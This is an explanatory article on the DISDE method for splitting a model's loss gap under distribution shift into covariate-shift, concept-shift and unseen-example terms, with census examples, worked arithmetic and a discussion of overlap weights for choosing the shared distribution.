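# Decomposing performance loss under distribution shift into covariate shift, concept shift and unseen-example error

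## Why a model's loss rises on new data, and the terms needed to say so

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data the model is later applied to. Models often make more mistakes after such a shift. Anyone with labelled data from the new setting can measure the increase in error, but cannot tell the reason from that number alone, because different changes in the world can lower accuracy by the same amount. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have therefore devised ways to divide the increase into parts. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2025) proposes three parts that add up exactly to the whole.

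In one test case, a model was trained on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. When applied to Maryland, it was right 61% of the time, a little over eight percentage points less than in West Virginia. The drop could have several causes. Maryland may have a larger share of people whose employment is hard to predict in either state. People with identical records may find work at different rates in the two states. Or Maryland may have residents of a kind that hardly occurred in the West Virginia data, so the model had few examples to learn from. More than one of these can be true at once, and a change that improves accuracy can hide part of the loss caused by another.

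### What the loss gap measures

X denotes the inputs (here the entries in a census record), Y the outcome (employed or not) and f the model, so f(X) is the model's prediction. A loss, ℓ(f(X), Y), is a number that measures how bad one prediction is, given the actual outcome. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its average over many people is the error rate, which is one minus the accuracy.

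The training distribution, P, is the distribution of inputs and outcomes from which the training data come. The target distribution, Q, is the one that produces the data met in use. A model's expected loss under either of them is its average loss over everything that distribution can produce, with each case counting in proportion to its probability. The loss gap is the difference:

$$\text{loss gap} = E_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)] - E_P[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

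For the employment model, the error rate rises from a little over 30% to 39%, a gap of about 0.084. Both error rates come from the same model, tested on different data. The definition also requires the loss to be an average of scores on single examples. The F1-score, a common measure that combines a classifier's precision and recall over a whole dataset, is not such an average, so the three-part division does not apply to it directly.

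A model can do worse on new data even when the data come from the same distribution as its training sample. This happens when the model has overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidental patterns in that sample, so its loss is lower there than on fresh examples. To keep this effect out of the loss gap, Cai and colleagues never measure a model's loss on the examples they fitted it to. In the census tests, they fitted the employment model on 80% of the data from the training distribution and measured its loss under P on the other 20%. They used no target data to fit the model, so they could use all of it to measure the loss under Q. Any drop in accuracy from the fitted 80% to the held-out 20% is due to overfitting and is not part of the loss gap.

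That separation can weaken if a modeller keeps adjusting a model in response to its score on the same held-out data, because this in effect fits the model to those data as well. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect it to be negligible in most reasonable uses, but they did not test this.

### What can differ between the two distributions

The probability of meeting a given input together with a given outcome is a product of two factors:

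$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

The factor p(x) is how often the input x occurs. The factor p(y | x), usually shortened to Y|X, is how outcomes are distributed among cases with that input. Q factors in the same way, so P and Q can differ only in how often inputs occur, in how outcomes are distributed for a given input, or in both.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of X. It occurs, for example, when a model trained in one state is used in another with an older population. Concept shift, which many authors call concept drift, is a change in Y|X. For example, after a large employer closes, people of the same age and schooling are less likely to have a job than before, even though the distribution of age and schooling has not changed.

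Definitions of covariate shift and concept shift vary. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, reserves each name for the pure case in which the other factor stays fixed. It also lists label shift, which comes from factoring the same joint distribution the other way round, into the frequency of each outcome and the distribution of inputs given the outcome. Pure cases are convenient for theory, but *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes shifts in several components at once as the most realistic category, and a method for splitting a loss gap must handle them. It is therefore more useful to define each term as a change in its own factor, whether or not the other factor also changes.

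Neither definition mentions the model. The link between a shift and a loss runs through the conditional risk, the model's average loss at one particular input:

$$R_P(x) = E_P[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid X=x], \qquad R_Q(x) = E_Q[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid X=x].$$

Suppose the model predicts "employed" for everyone with a certain record. If 80% of such people in the training state have jobs, the conditional risk there is 0.20. If only 65% of such people in the target state have jobs, it is 0.35, although the model has made the same prediction about the same kind of person. Averaging the conditional risk over all inputs gives back the expected loss, so the loss gap is also

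$$E_Q[R_Q(X)] - E_P[R_P(X)].$$

Written this way, the gap has two sources. Covariate shift changes how much weight each input gets in the average, and concept shift changes the risk at a given input.

A shift therefore need not do any harm. If 90% of those people in the target state had been employed, there would still have been a concept shift, but the model's risk would have fallen to 0.10. A covariate shift changes the expected loss only if the model's risk varies across inputs, as it does in employment data. Cai and colleagues point out that people under 18 generally have no job, which makes their employment easy to predict, while people between 18 and 25 are harder to predict because they may or may not still be in school. A target population with more 20-year-olds and fewer 15-year-olds would raise the error rate even if the relationship between age and employment stayed the same.

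The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. If the training data come only from people aged 25 or under, a 60-year-old lies outside the support of P, and R_P(60) is undefined because P has no outcomes at that age to average. The model still produces a prediction for a 60-year-old, and R_Q(60) exists, but it can't be compared with outcomes under P. Namkoong's lecture slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, illustrate this with age as the only input. They show two risk curves, each covering only the ages in its own population, with a middle range where both exist. Comparing Y|X is meaningful only in that range, which is called the common support. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) likewise treats the usual notion of concept shift as ill-defined when supports do not match, and proposes a different definition.

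### Why the cause matters

The practical reason to divide up a loss gap is that the available repairs differ in cost and in what they can fix. Namkoong writes on one slide, "Different shifts warrant different interventions". On *Research*, a web page of project summaries, Cai asks whether the owner of a model that does worse on new data should adapt the model or collect more data, and if more data, from where.

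Reweighting is usually the cheapest repair. It gives the existing training examples unequal weights, so that together they resemble the target population, and then fits or scores the model again. It needs inputs from the target distribution but no new outcomes, which are often the expensive part. The standard weight for an example with input x is the ratio q(x)/p(x) of its target frequency to its training frequency, and a line of algebra is enough to see what the weights achieve:

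$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,R_P(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,R_P(x).$$

The right-hand side uses the target's mix of inputs but still uses the training distribution's risk, R_P. It equals the true expected loss under Q if R_Q equals R_P at every input, but generally not otherwise. If the outcomes that follow from an input have changed, reweighting old examples cannot supply the new outcomes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction for medical imaging, where reweighting can often repair part of the damage from a change in P(X) but becomes unreliable once P(Y|X) changes. The ratio is also undefined where p(x) is zero, and where p(x) is tiny, a few training examples receive enormous weights.

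*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) illustrates how a wrong guess about the cause of a shift can lead to poor performance estimates. It compared ways of estimating the F1-score, on shifted data, of a classifier that predicts which customers will leave a service. Reweighting was accurate when the customer population had changed, but its error was substantially larger than the baseline's when the shift came from a failed join in the data or from a mixture of causes. Optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another, beat the baseline under the failed join but did much worse than the baseline when customers had changed their behaviour. Each technique relies on an assumption about what happened, and the observed inputs alone are not enough to determine which assumption is right.

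If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, adding an input variable may help repair the model. The West Virginia model had no information about education, which affects employment. Marylanders tend to have more education, so two people with the same record in the two states had different chances of a job. When Cai and colleagues added education to the West Virginia data and refitted the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Obtaining one more variable for people already in a dataset can cost much less than collecting enough records in a new state to train a new model there.

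*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* names three possible sources of concept shift: the causal mechanism may have changed, a hidden variable may have a new distribution, or the way cases entered the data may distort the relation between inputs and outcome. All three look the same in the data but call for different solutions. Someone who learns that most of a loss gap comes from concept shift therefore knows that reweighting won't be enough, but still needs knowledge of the setting to choose a solution.

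Collecting new labelled data from the target distribution is the most general repair and often the most expensive. It is hard to avoid when the model fails on inputs that were rare in its training data, because reweighting that data or adding a column can't make up for the missing examples. Knowing which inputs cause the failure saves money, since the new sample can concentrate on them. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2023), a paper on a different attribution method, also starts from developers' need to find the root cause of a failure when several causes may be acting together.

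### The three-term method

Cai and colleagues first presented their method in 2022, at a workshop on distribution shift at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The workshop abstract already has the three parts in nearly their final wording. A preprint followed in March 2023, and a conference version appeared at the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing the same year. The method is now called DISDE, for DIstribution Shift DEcomposition. The journal version was first published in *Operations Research* in 2025, the year Namkoong (2025) lists in a curriculum vitae. *In This Issue*, the contents page of the publisher INFORMS, gives an online date of 18 December 2025 and lists the article on pages 898–916 of the March–April 2026 issue.

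The method first constructs a distribution of X, called the shared distribution S, over only the inputs that both P and Q produce. It then uses S as an intermediate step between P and Q.

- The covariate-shift term is the change in loss on moving from the training mix of inputs to the shared mix, with outcomes still following P. It is positive when inputs that are familiar from training, but hard for the model, have gained ground.
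- The concept-shift term is the change in loss when the inputs stay at the shared mix and the outcomes follow Q instead of P.
- The unseen-example term is the change in loss on moving from the shared mix to the full target mix, with outcomes following Q. It is positive when the model does worse on the inputs that are common in the target and were scarce or missing in training.

The names can mislead, because a change in the distribution of X produces both the covariate-shift term and the unseen-example term, and much of the literature would put both under covariate shift. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on the validation of credit-risk models, attributes the harm of covariate shift to a population that has moved into a region underrepresented in the training data. In the three-term method, that harm belongs to the unseen-example term. Cai and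 colleagues keep the two terms apart because the repairs differ. Reweighting can help with familiar inputs that have become more common, while inputs that are scarce in the training data may require new data.

The unseen-example term also covers examples that are rare in training. The abstract of *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* uses the phrase "infrequent or unseen during training", while Operations Research's *In This Issue* (2026), which summarises the article for general readers, describes the term as poor performance on regions "absent from the training data". A 60-year-old is strictly unseen, or outside the support of P, if the training data come only from people aged 25 or under. If the training distribution includes a few 60-year-olds among thousands of students, the same person is inside the support but rare, and the unseen-example term still includes most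 of the model's error on people of that age.

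## The three-term split and a worked example

The loss gap compares the average of R_Q over the target mix of inputs with the average of R_P over the training mix. Both the mix and the risk differ between those two averages, so we have to change them one at a time to see what each contributes. Cai and colleagues do this by computing four averages, and the three terms are the differences between successive averages. They give two reasons for not plotting the risk curves and distributions of X instead. Estimating a whole risk curve is hard, especially when labelled target data are scarce, and the plot is unreadable when X has many columns.

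### Deriving the identity

Let S be any distribution of X that puts probability only on inputs in the common support. S has no outcomes of its own, and nobody collects data from it. It serves only as a set of weights, so that the average of a risk R over S is

$$E_S[R(X)] = \sum_x s(x)\,R(x).$$

Both P and Q can produce every input that S can produce. R_P and R_Q are therefore both defined wherever S needs them, and the averages E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q] both exist. Adding and subtracting these two averages leaves the gap unchanged:

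$$E_Q[R_Q] - E_P[R_P] = E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q] + E_S[R_Q] - E_S[R_P] + E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P].$$

Grouping the right-hand side in pairs, and starting from the training end, gives the three terms:

$$\text{loss gap} = \underbrace{E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{concept shift}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unseen examples}}.$$

This is a telescoping sum. Each intermediate average appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. The cancellation works for any S inside the common support, any model, and any loss that is an average of scores on single examples. The shift can be large, more than one factor can change, and X need not cause Y. The derivation uses only one fact about probability, that averaging the conditional risk gives the expected loss, and this is true of every joint distribution.

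The estimated terms also add up to the total, because they are differences between the same four estimated averages. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual terms are right.

### Three age groups

Suppose a model predicts employment from age group alone (young, middle or old), and the loss is its error rate. The training population has no old people, but 40% of the target population is old. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

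| | Young | Middle | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share under P | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Share under Q | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share under S | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0 |
| R_P, error with training outcomes | 0.10 | 0.30 | undefined |
| R_Q, error with target outcomes | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The shares under S come from the formula that Cai and colleagues use by default, one of several they consider:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

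For the young group this gives 0.8 × 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.160, for the middle group 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.133, and for the old group zero, because p(old) is zero. Dividing each value by their total, 0.293, gives shares that add up to one. The four averages follow directly.

| Average | Calculation | Value | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| E_P[R_P] | 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 | 0.140 | |
| E_S[R_P] | 0.545 × 0.10 + 0.455 × 0.30 | 0.191 | 0.051, covariate shift |
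| E_S[R_Q] | 0.545 × 0.15 + 0.455 × 0.35 | 0.241 | 0.050, concept shift |
| E_Q[R_Q] | 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.60 | 0.410 | 0.169, unseen examples |

The error rate rises from 0.14 to 0.41, and the three terms add up to that 0.27 increase. The unseen-example term makes up about 63% of the increase. A different S would have given different terms with the same total. For instance, if S had consisted entirely of middle-aged people, the terms would have been 0.16, 0.05 and 0.06.

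### Why the route goes through S

It would be simpler to leave S out: change the mix of inputs from P to Q while outcomes still follow P, then switch the outcomes to Q. The point in between would be the average of R_P over the target population,

$$E_Q[R_P] = 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times R_P(\text{old}) = 0.14 + 0.4\,R_P(\text{old}).$$

But R_P(old) is the model's error on old people whose outcomes follow the training distribution P, and P contains no old people. The error rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 1. If it were 0, the change of mix would account for none of the gap and concept shift for all 0.27. If it were 1, the change of mix would account for 0.40 and concept shift for −0.13, which would mean that the relation between age and employment had changed in a way that lowered the model's error. The data fit both accounts equally well, and more data from P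 would not help to choose between them.

This is a general problem. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* proves that an average of conditional probabilities is arbitrary when it is taken over inputs outside the support of the distribution that defines those probabilities. *Why did the Model Fail?* reweights training examples to stand in for target ones. It avoids the problem by assuming that the target's support lies within the training support, but the old group violates that assumption.

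Because the split goes through S, the old group enters only in the last step, from S to Q, and that step uses only R_Q. Every number in the calculation could therefore be estimated from data.

The switch could also be made in the opposite order, outcomes first and mix second. The intermediate value would then be E_P[R_Q], which exists in this example because the target contains every group in the training data. It equals 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.19, which would assign 0.05 to concept shift and 0.22 to the change of mix. This split is valid and is the three-term identity with S set equal to P, which makes the covariate-shift term zero. However, the 0.22 combines the growth of the familiar middle-aged group with the arrival of old people, and the split stops working if the training data include a group that the target lacks. If each population had a group of its own, neither order would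 work, but the three-term split still would, with S confined to the groups they share.

### What moves each term

The covariate-shift term keeps outcomes at P and moves the inputs from P to S. In the example, this raises the middle-aged share from 0.2 to 0.455. The model's error is 0.20 higher in that group than among the young, so the average error rises by 0.255 × 0.20, or 0.051. The term is large when the inputs that the two populations share are harder for the model than a typical training input. This can happen because easy cases drop out. For example, a training set with many young children, whose employment is trivial to predict, would have a low error rate that no adult target population could match. If the training data contain many hard cases that the target lacks, the term is negative.

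When the covariate-shift term is large, Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting or domain adaptation, a family of methods that fit a model to labelled training data and adjust it to the target. They expect data from the shared region to support a good model for the target if Y|X is the same in the training and target data. In the example Y|X differs, since R_Q exceeds R_P by 0.05 in both of the groups that can be compared.

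That difference of 0.05 is the concept-shift term, which keeps the inputs at S and switches the outcomes from P to Q. The term is positive when the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes raises the model's error, and negative when it lowers it. Because the term is an average, changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so a value near zero does not show that Y|X is stable. If the error had risen by 0.10 among the young and fallen by 0.12 among the middle-aged, the term would have been zero despite a large concept shift in both groups.

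When the concept-shift term is large, Cai and colleagues suggest labelling new target data or finding an extra input X′ that makes the distribution of Y given X and X′ similar in both places. In the West Virginia case, education is an example of such an input.

In the last step, from S to Q, outcomes follow Q throughout and only the mix of inputs changes. Cai and colleagues use "newer examples" for all inputs that are more common under Q than under S, not only those absent from the training data. In the example, most of the unseen-example term of 0.169 comes from old people, who are absent from the training data. They make up 40% of the target, and their error is 0.60 against an average of 0.241 under S, which contributes 0.4 × 0.359, or 0.144. The remaining 0.025, about 15% of the term, comes from familiar groups, because middle-aged people make up two-thirds of the target residents who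 are not old, compared with 45% under S. The suggested repair is to collect newer examples and retrain or fine-tune the model on them.

The term does not show why the model does badly on old people. Their outcomes may be hard for any model to predict, or this model may be extrapolating badly from younger people. If an input is rare but not absent in training, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can also add to the term, because the step to Q uses only target outcomes.

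Unseen or rare inputs can also be easier than familiar ones, which makes the term negative. In the supplement to their article, Cai and colleagues took an employment model trained on the whole population and compared its accuracy on two overlapping groups, people aged 25 or under (P) and people aged 18 or over (Q). The shared distribution, S, consists roughly of people aged 18 to 25. Accuracy fell from P to S, because S leaves out the easily predicted under-18s, and then rose from S to Q. Comparing only P and Q would miss this dip. When terms have opposite signs, it also makes little sense to express them as percentages of the gap, since one term can be larger than the gap itself.

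### Accounting for a gap and closing it

The identity accounts for a difference between two averages, but it does not prove that any particular intervention would remove a term. Cai and colleagues describe DISDE as a diagnostic that can help to choose between possible interventions but does not propose new ones.

Kitagawa–Blinder–Oaxaca decompositions, an older family of methods used in social science, have the same limit. They divide a difference in average outcome between two groups, such as a wage gap, into a part due to different characteristics and a part due to different returns to the same characteristics. Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, write that these decompositions "do not answer any causal question by design". Reading a component as the effect of changing something, such as the share of people who finish college, requires further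 assumptions. One is conditional ignorability, which here means that among people of the same group and background, finishing college is unrelated to what they would earn with or without a degree. Yu and Elwert add that researchers rarely state such assumptions.

*Why did the Model Fail?* uses an example to show that a loss gap reveals little about the process behind it. In one case, an input X is drawn from a normal distribution and the outcome Y is X plus random noise. In the other, Y is drawn first and X is Y plus noise. Only the mean of the variable drawn first changes between training and target. For a linear model scored by squared error, the loss gap is the same in both cases. For example, if the model is f(x) = x/2 and the mean moves from 0 to 2, the expected loss rises by 1 in each.

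The three-term split distinguishes the two cases, but its labels are easy to misread. When X comes first, Y|X has not changed, so the concept-shift term is zero and the whole gap falls in the terms for the mix of inputs. When Y comes first, the conditional risk at every x is 0.5 under P and 1.5 under Q, so the whole gap falls in the concept-shift term. Yet the process that generates X from Y is unchanged, and only the frequencies of the outcomes differ. Someone who took "concept shift" to mean that the mechanism had broken would look for a fault that does not exist. *Why did the Model Fail?* concludes that assigning a gap to mechanisms requires knowledge of how the data arise, which its method takes in the form of a causal graph.

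Even when the cause is correctly identified, the size of a term is a poor predictor of how much a repair will help. All three terms describe one fixed model, but a repair replaces that model and so changes both R_P and R_Q. The gain can exceed the term, as in the West Virginia case, where the concept-shift term was about 6.3 percentage points but adding education raised accuracy in Maryland by about nine points because it also improved the model in general.

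The gain can also fall far short of the unseen-example term. In the three-group example, suppose the modeller collects data on old people and the model's errors on the other groups don't change. To bring the term to zero, the error on old people would have to fall from 0.60 to about 0.18, which is half the error on the middle-aged. If no model could get the error on old people below 0.40, the target error rate could fall only from 0.41 to 0.33, and the term would still be at least 0.089.

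Expected loss combines error that a better model could avoid with error that no model using these inputs could avoid. To separate them, Cai and colleagues also applied the split to regret, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of a model fitted to the population in question. They did this for the two overlapping age groups, using a separate model trained on each group as the standard. From S to Q, the original model's accuracy improved, so the unseen-example term was negative, but the model's regret rose. It made fewer mistakes on the wider adult population than on people aged 18 to 25, but fell further short of what a model fitted to that population could achieve, so refitting would help more there.

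## Common support and the choice of a shared distribution

The shared distribution S may assign probability only to inputs that both P and Q can produce. Many distributions meet that condition, and the sizes of the three terms depend on which one the analyst picks.

### Why concept shift has no value outside the common support

When an input has positive probability, its conditional distribution is a simple ratio, p(y | x) = p(x, y)/p(x). When p(x) is zero, the ratio is 0/0. Continuous inputs such as exact income complicate matters, because every single value then has probability zero. Probability theory therefore defines conditional probabilities through averages. A function P(A | x) counts as the conditional probability of an event A if, for every set B of inputs,

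$$P(A \text{ and } X \in B) = \int_B P(A \mid x)\, dP(x).$$

If P gives a set of inputs U probability zero, the integral over U is zero whatever values the function takes there, so any values on U satisfy the definition.

Hongbo Chen and Li Charlie Xia state this as a lemma in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (ICML 2026). If the support of a second input distribution P′ includes a point outside the support of P, then some region U around that point has probability zero under P and positive probability under P′. Replacing P(A | x) on U with any constant c between 0 and 1 leaves a valid conditional probability under P. But its average over P′ then includes the term c·P′(U), so raising c from 0 to 1 raises the average by P′(U). In the age example, U is the old group, which is why the average of R_P over the target had no definite value.

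The lemma undermines some earlier error bounds. Learning theorists often bound a model's target error by its training error plus a measure of the shift. In a bound that Zhao and colleagues published in 2019, labels are a fixed function of the input, f_P in training and f_Q in the target, with values between 0 and 1:

$$\text{target error} \le \text{training error} + d(P_X, Q_X) + \min\{E_P|f_P - f_Q|,\; E_Q|f_P - f_Q|\}.$$

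The middle term measures how far apart the input distributions are, and the last measures concept shift. The average over Q needs f_P at every target input, including those the training distribution never produces, and the average over P needs f_Q at every training input. In the age example, the target contains every training group, so the average over P is still defined and the bound can use it. If each population had a group that the other lacked, neither average would be defined. Chen and Xia conclude that such a bound can be loose and can be estimated only on synthetic tasks, where researchers know the label functions because they wrote them.

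They ran such a task with ten normally distributed inputs, and the older bound became looser than their own as the shifts grew. The experiment is evidence that the older bound deteriorates when overlap is poor, but it does not test the strict mismatch in the lemma, because a normal distribution and a shifted copy of it have the same support.

Averaging R_Q − R_P over S alone avoids the problem. Chen and Xia (2025), in an earlier version of their work, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, likewise define the shift at a single input only for inputs in both supports. They add that other fields assume mismatched supports away, with assumptions such as positivity in causal inference and absolute continuity in measure theory. When inputs are continuous, the exact condition on S is absolute continuity with respect to both P and Q, which means that any set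 of inputs with probability zero under P or Q must have probability zero under S.

The cost of this restriction is that the concept-shift term carries no information about the rest of the target.

### Three formulas for S

Cai and colleagues want S to have high density where p and q are both high, and low density where either is low. Three of the formulas they consider are

$$s \propto \frac{pq}{p+q}, \qquad s \propto \min(p,q), \qquad s \propto \begin{cases} p+q & \text{if } \min(p/q,\, q/p) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

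The last formula keeps the pooled population but drops every input that is more than 1/ε times as common in one distribution as in the other. If P and Q have the same inputs in the same proportions, all three formulas return that distribution.

In the three-group example, min(p, q) is 0.2 for the young, 0.2 for the middle-aged and zero for the old, so S is half young and half middle-aged. The average error over S is 0.20 with training outcomes and 0.25 with target outcomes, and the three terms are 0.06, 0.05 and 0.16.

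| Formula for S | Young | Middle | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Unseen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pq/(p+q) | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.169 |
| min(p, q) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.160 |
| p+q, ε up to 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.185 |
| p+q, ε from just above 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0.060 |

The first two rows are close because, for any p and q, pq/(p+q) equals min(p, q) times max(p, q)/(p+q), a factor that lies between one half and one. After rescaling, the two versions of S therefore differ by at most a factor of two at any input.

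In the cut-off version, by contrast, raising ε from 0.25 to 0.26 removes every young person from S, because their density ratio is 0.25. The covariate-shift term then rises from 0.035 to 0.160 and the unseen-example term falls from 0.185 to 0.060, although neither the data nor the model has changed. Raising ε above 0.5, the density ratio for the middle-aged, leaves S empty.

The concept-shift column stays at 0.050 only because the error rises by the same amount in both shared groups. If the error had risen by 0.10 among the young and not at all among the middle-aged, the values in the four rows would have been 0.055, 0.050, 0.063 and 0, and an analyst using the last row would have found no concept shift.

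In their supplement, Cai and colleagues repeated three comparisons on census data with each formula, trying cut-offs of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125. One comparison applied the West Virginia model to Maryland. The other two applied models to the general population, one trained only on people aged 25 or under and the other on data that overrepresented them. They found the splits "generally not too sensitive" to the formula, as long as the cut-off was reasonable. They still advise against the cut-off version, because the analyst has to choose ε and the choice affects the split. The checks are reassuring for pq/(p+q) and min(p, q), but all three use the same kind of census records, so they don't show how stable the split is on other data.

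### Overlap weights and the variance argument

Causal inference has a closely related problem. Researchers who compare treated with untreated patients outside a randomised trial need similar patients in both groups. They check this with the propensity score, e(x), the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives the treatment. Where e(x) is near 0 or 1, almost all patients with those characteristics are in one group, so the other group has few patients to compare them with.

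Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, describe a family of solutions. The analyst multiplies the density of the pooled population by a chosen function h(x) and compares the two groups over the result. To translate this into the terms used here, let the target examples be the treated group, the training examples the untreated group, and the model's loss the outcome. With equal numbers from P and Q, the pooled density is (p+q)/2 and e(x) is q/(p+q). Three of their choices of h then reproduce the three formulas for S:

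| Name in Li and colleagues | h(x) | Resulting S |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | e(1 − e) | pq/(p+q) |
| Matching | min(e, 1 − e) | min(p, q) |
| Truncated | 1 if e is between a and 1 − a, otherwise 0 | p+q with a cut-off, where a = ε/(1+ε) |

Borrowing these weights requires no assumption about causes. Li and colleagues also designed them for descriptive comparisons, such as between cohorts from different years. When the outcome is loss, the weighted difference is the concept-shift term.

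Overlap weights are proportional to each case's probability of belonging to the other group. A West Virginian whose record would be common in Maryland therefore gets more weight than one whose record would be rare there. The weight on a training example is proportional to q/(p+q), which cannot exceed one, whereas the ordinary reweighting ratio q/p has no upper limit.

Epidemiologists and statisticians share Cai and colleagues' complaint about cut-offs. Li and colleagues mention an example in which dropping everyone with a propensity score below 0.1 or above 0.9 removes 90% of the study sample, and they say there is no strong theoretical guidance for choosing the limit. *Addressing Extreme Propensity Scores via the Overlap Weights* (2019) also describes trimming as sensitive to the cut-off and wasteful of data.

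There is a statistical reason to prefer pq/(p+q) in particular. The estimated concept-shift term is the difference between two weighted averages, one over the target sample with weights s/q and one over the training sample with weights s/p. Suppose there are n examples in all, a share α of them from Q. Suppose also that the weights are known and that losses vary around R_P(x) and R_Q(x) with the same variance v at every input. The part of the estimate's variance that comes from this scatter is approximately

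$$\frac{v}{n}\left[\int \frac{s^2}{\alpha q}\,dx + \int \frac{s^2}{(1-\alpha)p}\,dx\right] = \frac{v}{n}\int s^2\,\frac{\alpha q + (1-\alpha)p}{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,pq}\,dx.$$

The density s must integrate to one. Under that constraint, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts the minimum where s is proportional to the reciprocal of the factor that multiplies s²:

$$s \propto \frac{pq}{\alpha q + (1-\alpha)p}.$$

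With equal samples, α is one half and this is pq/(p+q). Li and colleagues prove the same result in propensity-score notation. When target data are scarce, α is small, the denominator is close to p, and S approaches the target distribution over shared inputs. This is sensible because the few target losses then get nearly equal weights, and most of the reweighting is applied to the plentiful training examples.

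The supplement to Cai and colleagues' article gives a different formula for unequal samples, with α³ and (1 − α)³ in the denominator. Its derivation has two errors. First, Cai and colleagues multiply the two variances by α and 1 − α, but the variance of a difference between two sample averages requires dividing by them. Second, they replace (m/q)²π with 1/(α²π), where m is the pooled density and π = αq/m, but the expression equals α²/π. Correcting only the second error would give pq/(αp + (1 − α)q), which wrongly moves S towards P when target data are scarce. All these formulas agree when α is one half, so the default S is unaffected.

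Cai and colleagues advise against their variance-minimising version because it failed to reflect the known change in the input mix in the census test with too many young people. They attribute the curve in that test to the printed formula, so the result is weak evidence about the corrected one. A better reason to keep pq/(p+q) when sample sizes differ is that the terms would otherwise depend on how much data was collected. In the three-group example, with one target record for every nine training records, the corrected formula would raise the covariate-shift term from 0.051 to 0.085 and lower the unseen-example term from 0.169 to 0.135, even though the populations and the model are unchanged.

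The variance argument applies only to the concept-shift term. It also assumes that the loss has equal variance everywhere, but the variance of a zero-one loss is R(1 − R), which is 0.09 for the young under P and 0.23 for the middle-aged under Q. Li and colleagues expect overlap weights to remain efficient when variances differ moderately.

### When the two distributions barely overlap

The sum of pq/(p+q) over all inputs measures the overlap between P and Q. It is 0.5 when their input distributions are identical and zero when they share no inputs. In the three-group example it is 0.293. With equal sample sizes and equal variances, the variance of the concept-shift term is inversely proportional to this sum, so the estimate in the example is about as precise as one made with complete overlap and 59% as many records.

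Cai and colleagues warn against including a dataset identifier in X. A single such column can reduce the sum to zero. If the census records had a column for the state, every West Virginian would differ from every Marylander in that entry, so no complete record could occur in both states and S would not exist. A survey year or a hospital code can cause the same problem less obviously. Removing the column restores the comparison but changes the question, because any effect of living in Maryland that the remaining columns don't capture now counts as concept shift.

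Short of that extreme, S exists but rests on very few examples. A common approximation from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, which Li and colleagues also use, gives the effective size of a weighted sample as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If ten of 1,000 training records have a weight of 0.5 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.001, the effective sample size is about 14. An error rate near 30% estimated from 14 records has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, which is larger than the loss gap between West Virginia and Maryland.

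More input variables make such situations more likely. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that in medical and social studies, extra variables make it more plausible that the compared groups differ in nothing else that matters, but also make group membership easier to predict. The same trade-off applies to a loss gap. Adding education to the West Virginia data removes one cause of concept shift but gives the two states one more way to differ in X.

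*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how demanding overlap becomes when there are many covariates. The paper studies strict overlap, the condition that e(x) stays between some η and 1 − η at every input. With η = 0.1, each population must supply at least a tenth of the pooled cases at every input, so no classifier can tell the two populations apart with more than 90% accuracy. If a domain classifier, which estimates from X whether an example came from P or Q, were right 95% of the time on fresh examples, that would refute the condition.

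Their main theorem limits how far the two populations can differ in their averages. For equally large populations, η = 0.1, and d uncorrelated inputs that each have a standard deviation of one, it gives

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \left|\text{mean}_P(X_k) - \text{mean}_Q(X_k)\right| \le \frac{2.67}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

With 100 input variables, the means can differ by at most 0.27 standard deviations on average, and with 10,000 by at most 0.027. This limit does not depend on sample size, so collecting more data from the same populations does not help. However, the limit need not shrink as variables are added if a few hidden factors produce most of the variation in the inputs, because the inputs are then highly correlated. Strict overlap in many variables also adds no further restriction if membership of P or Q depends only on a short summary of those variables and that summary overlaps well.

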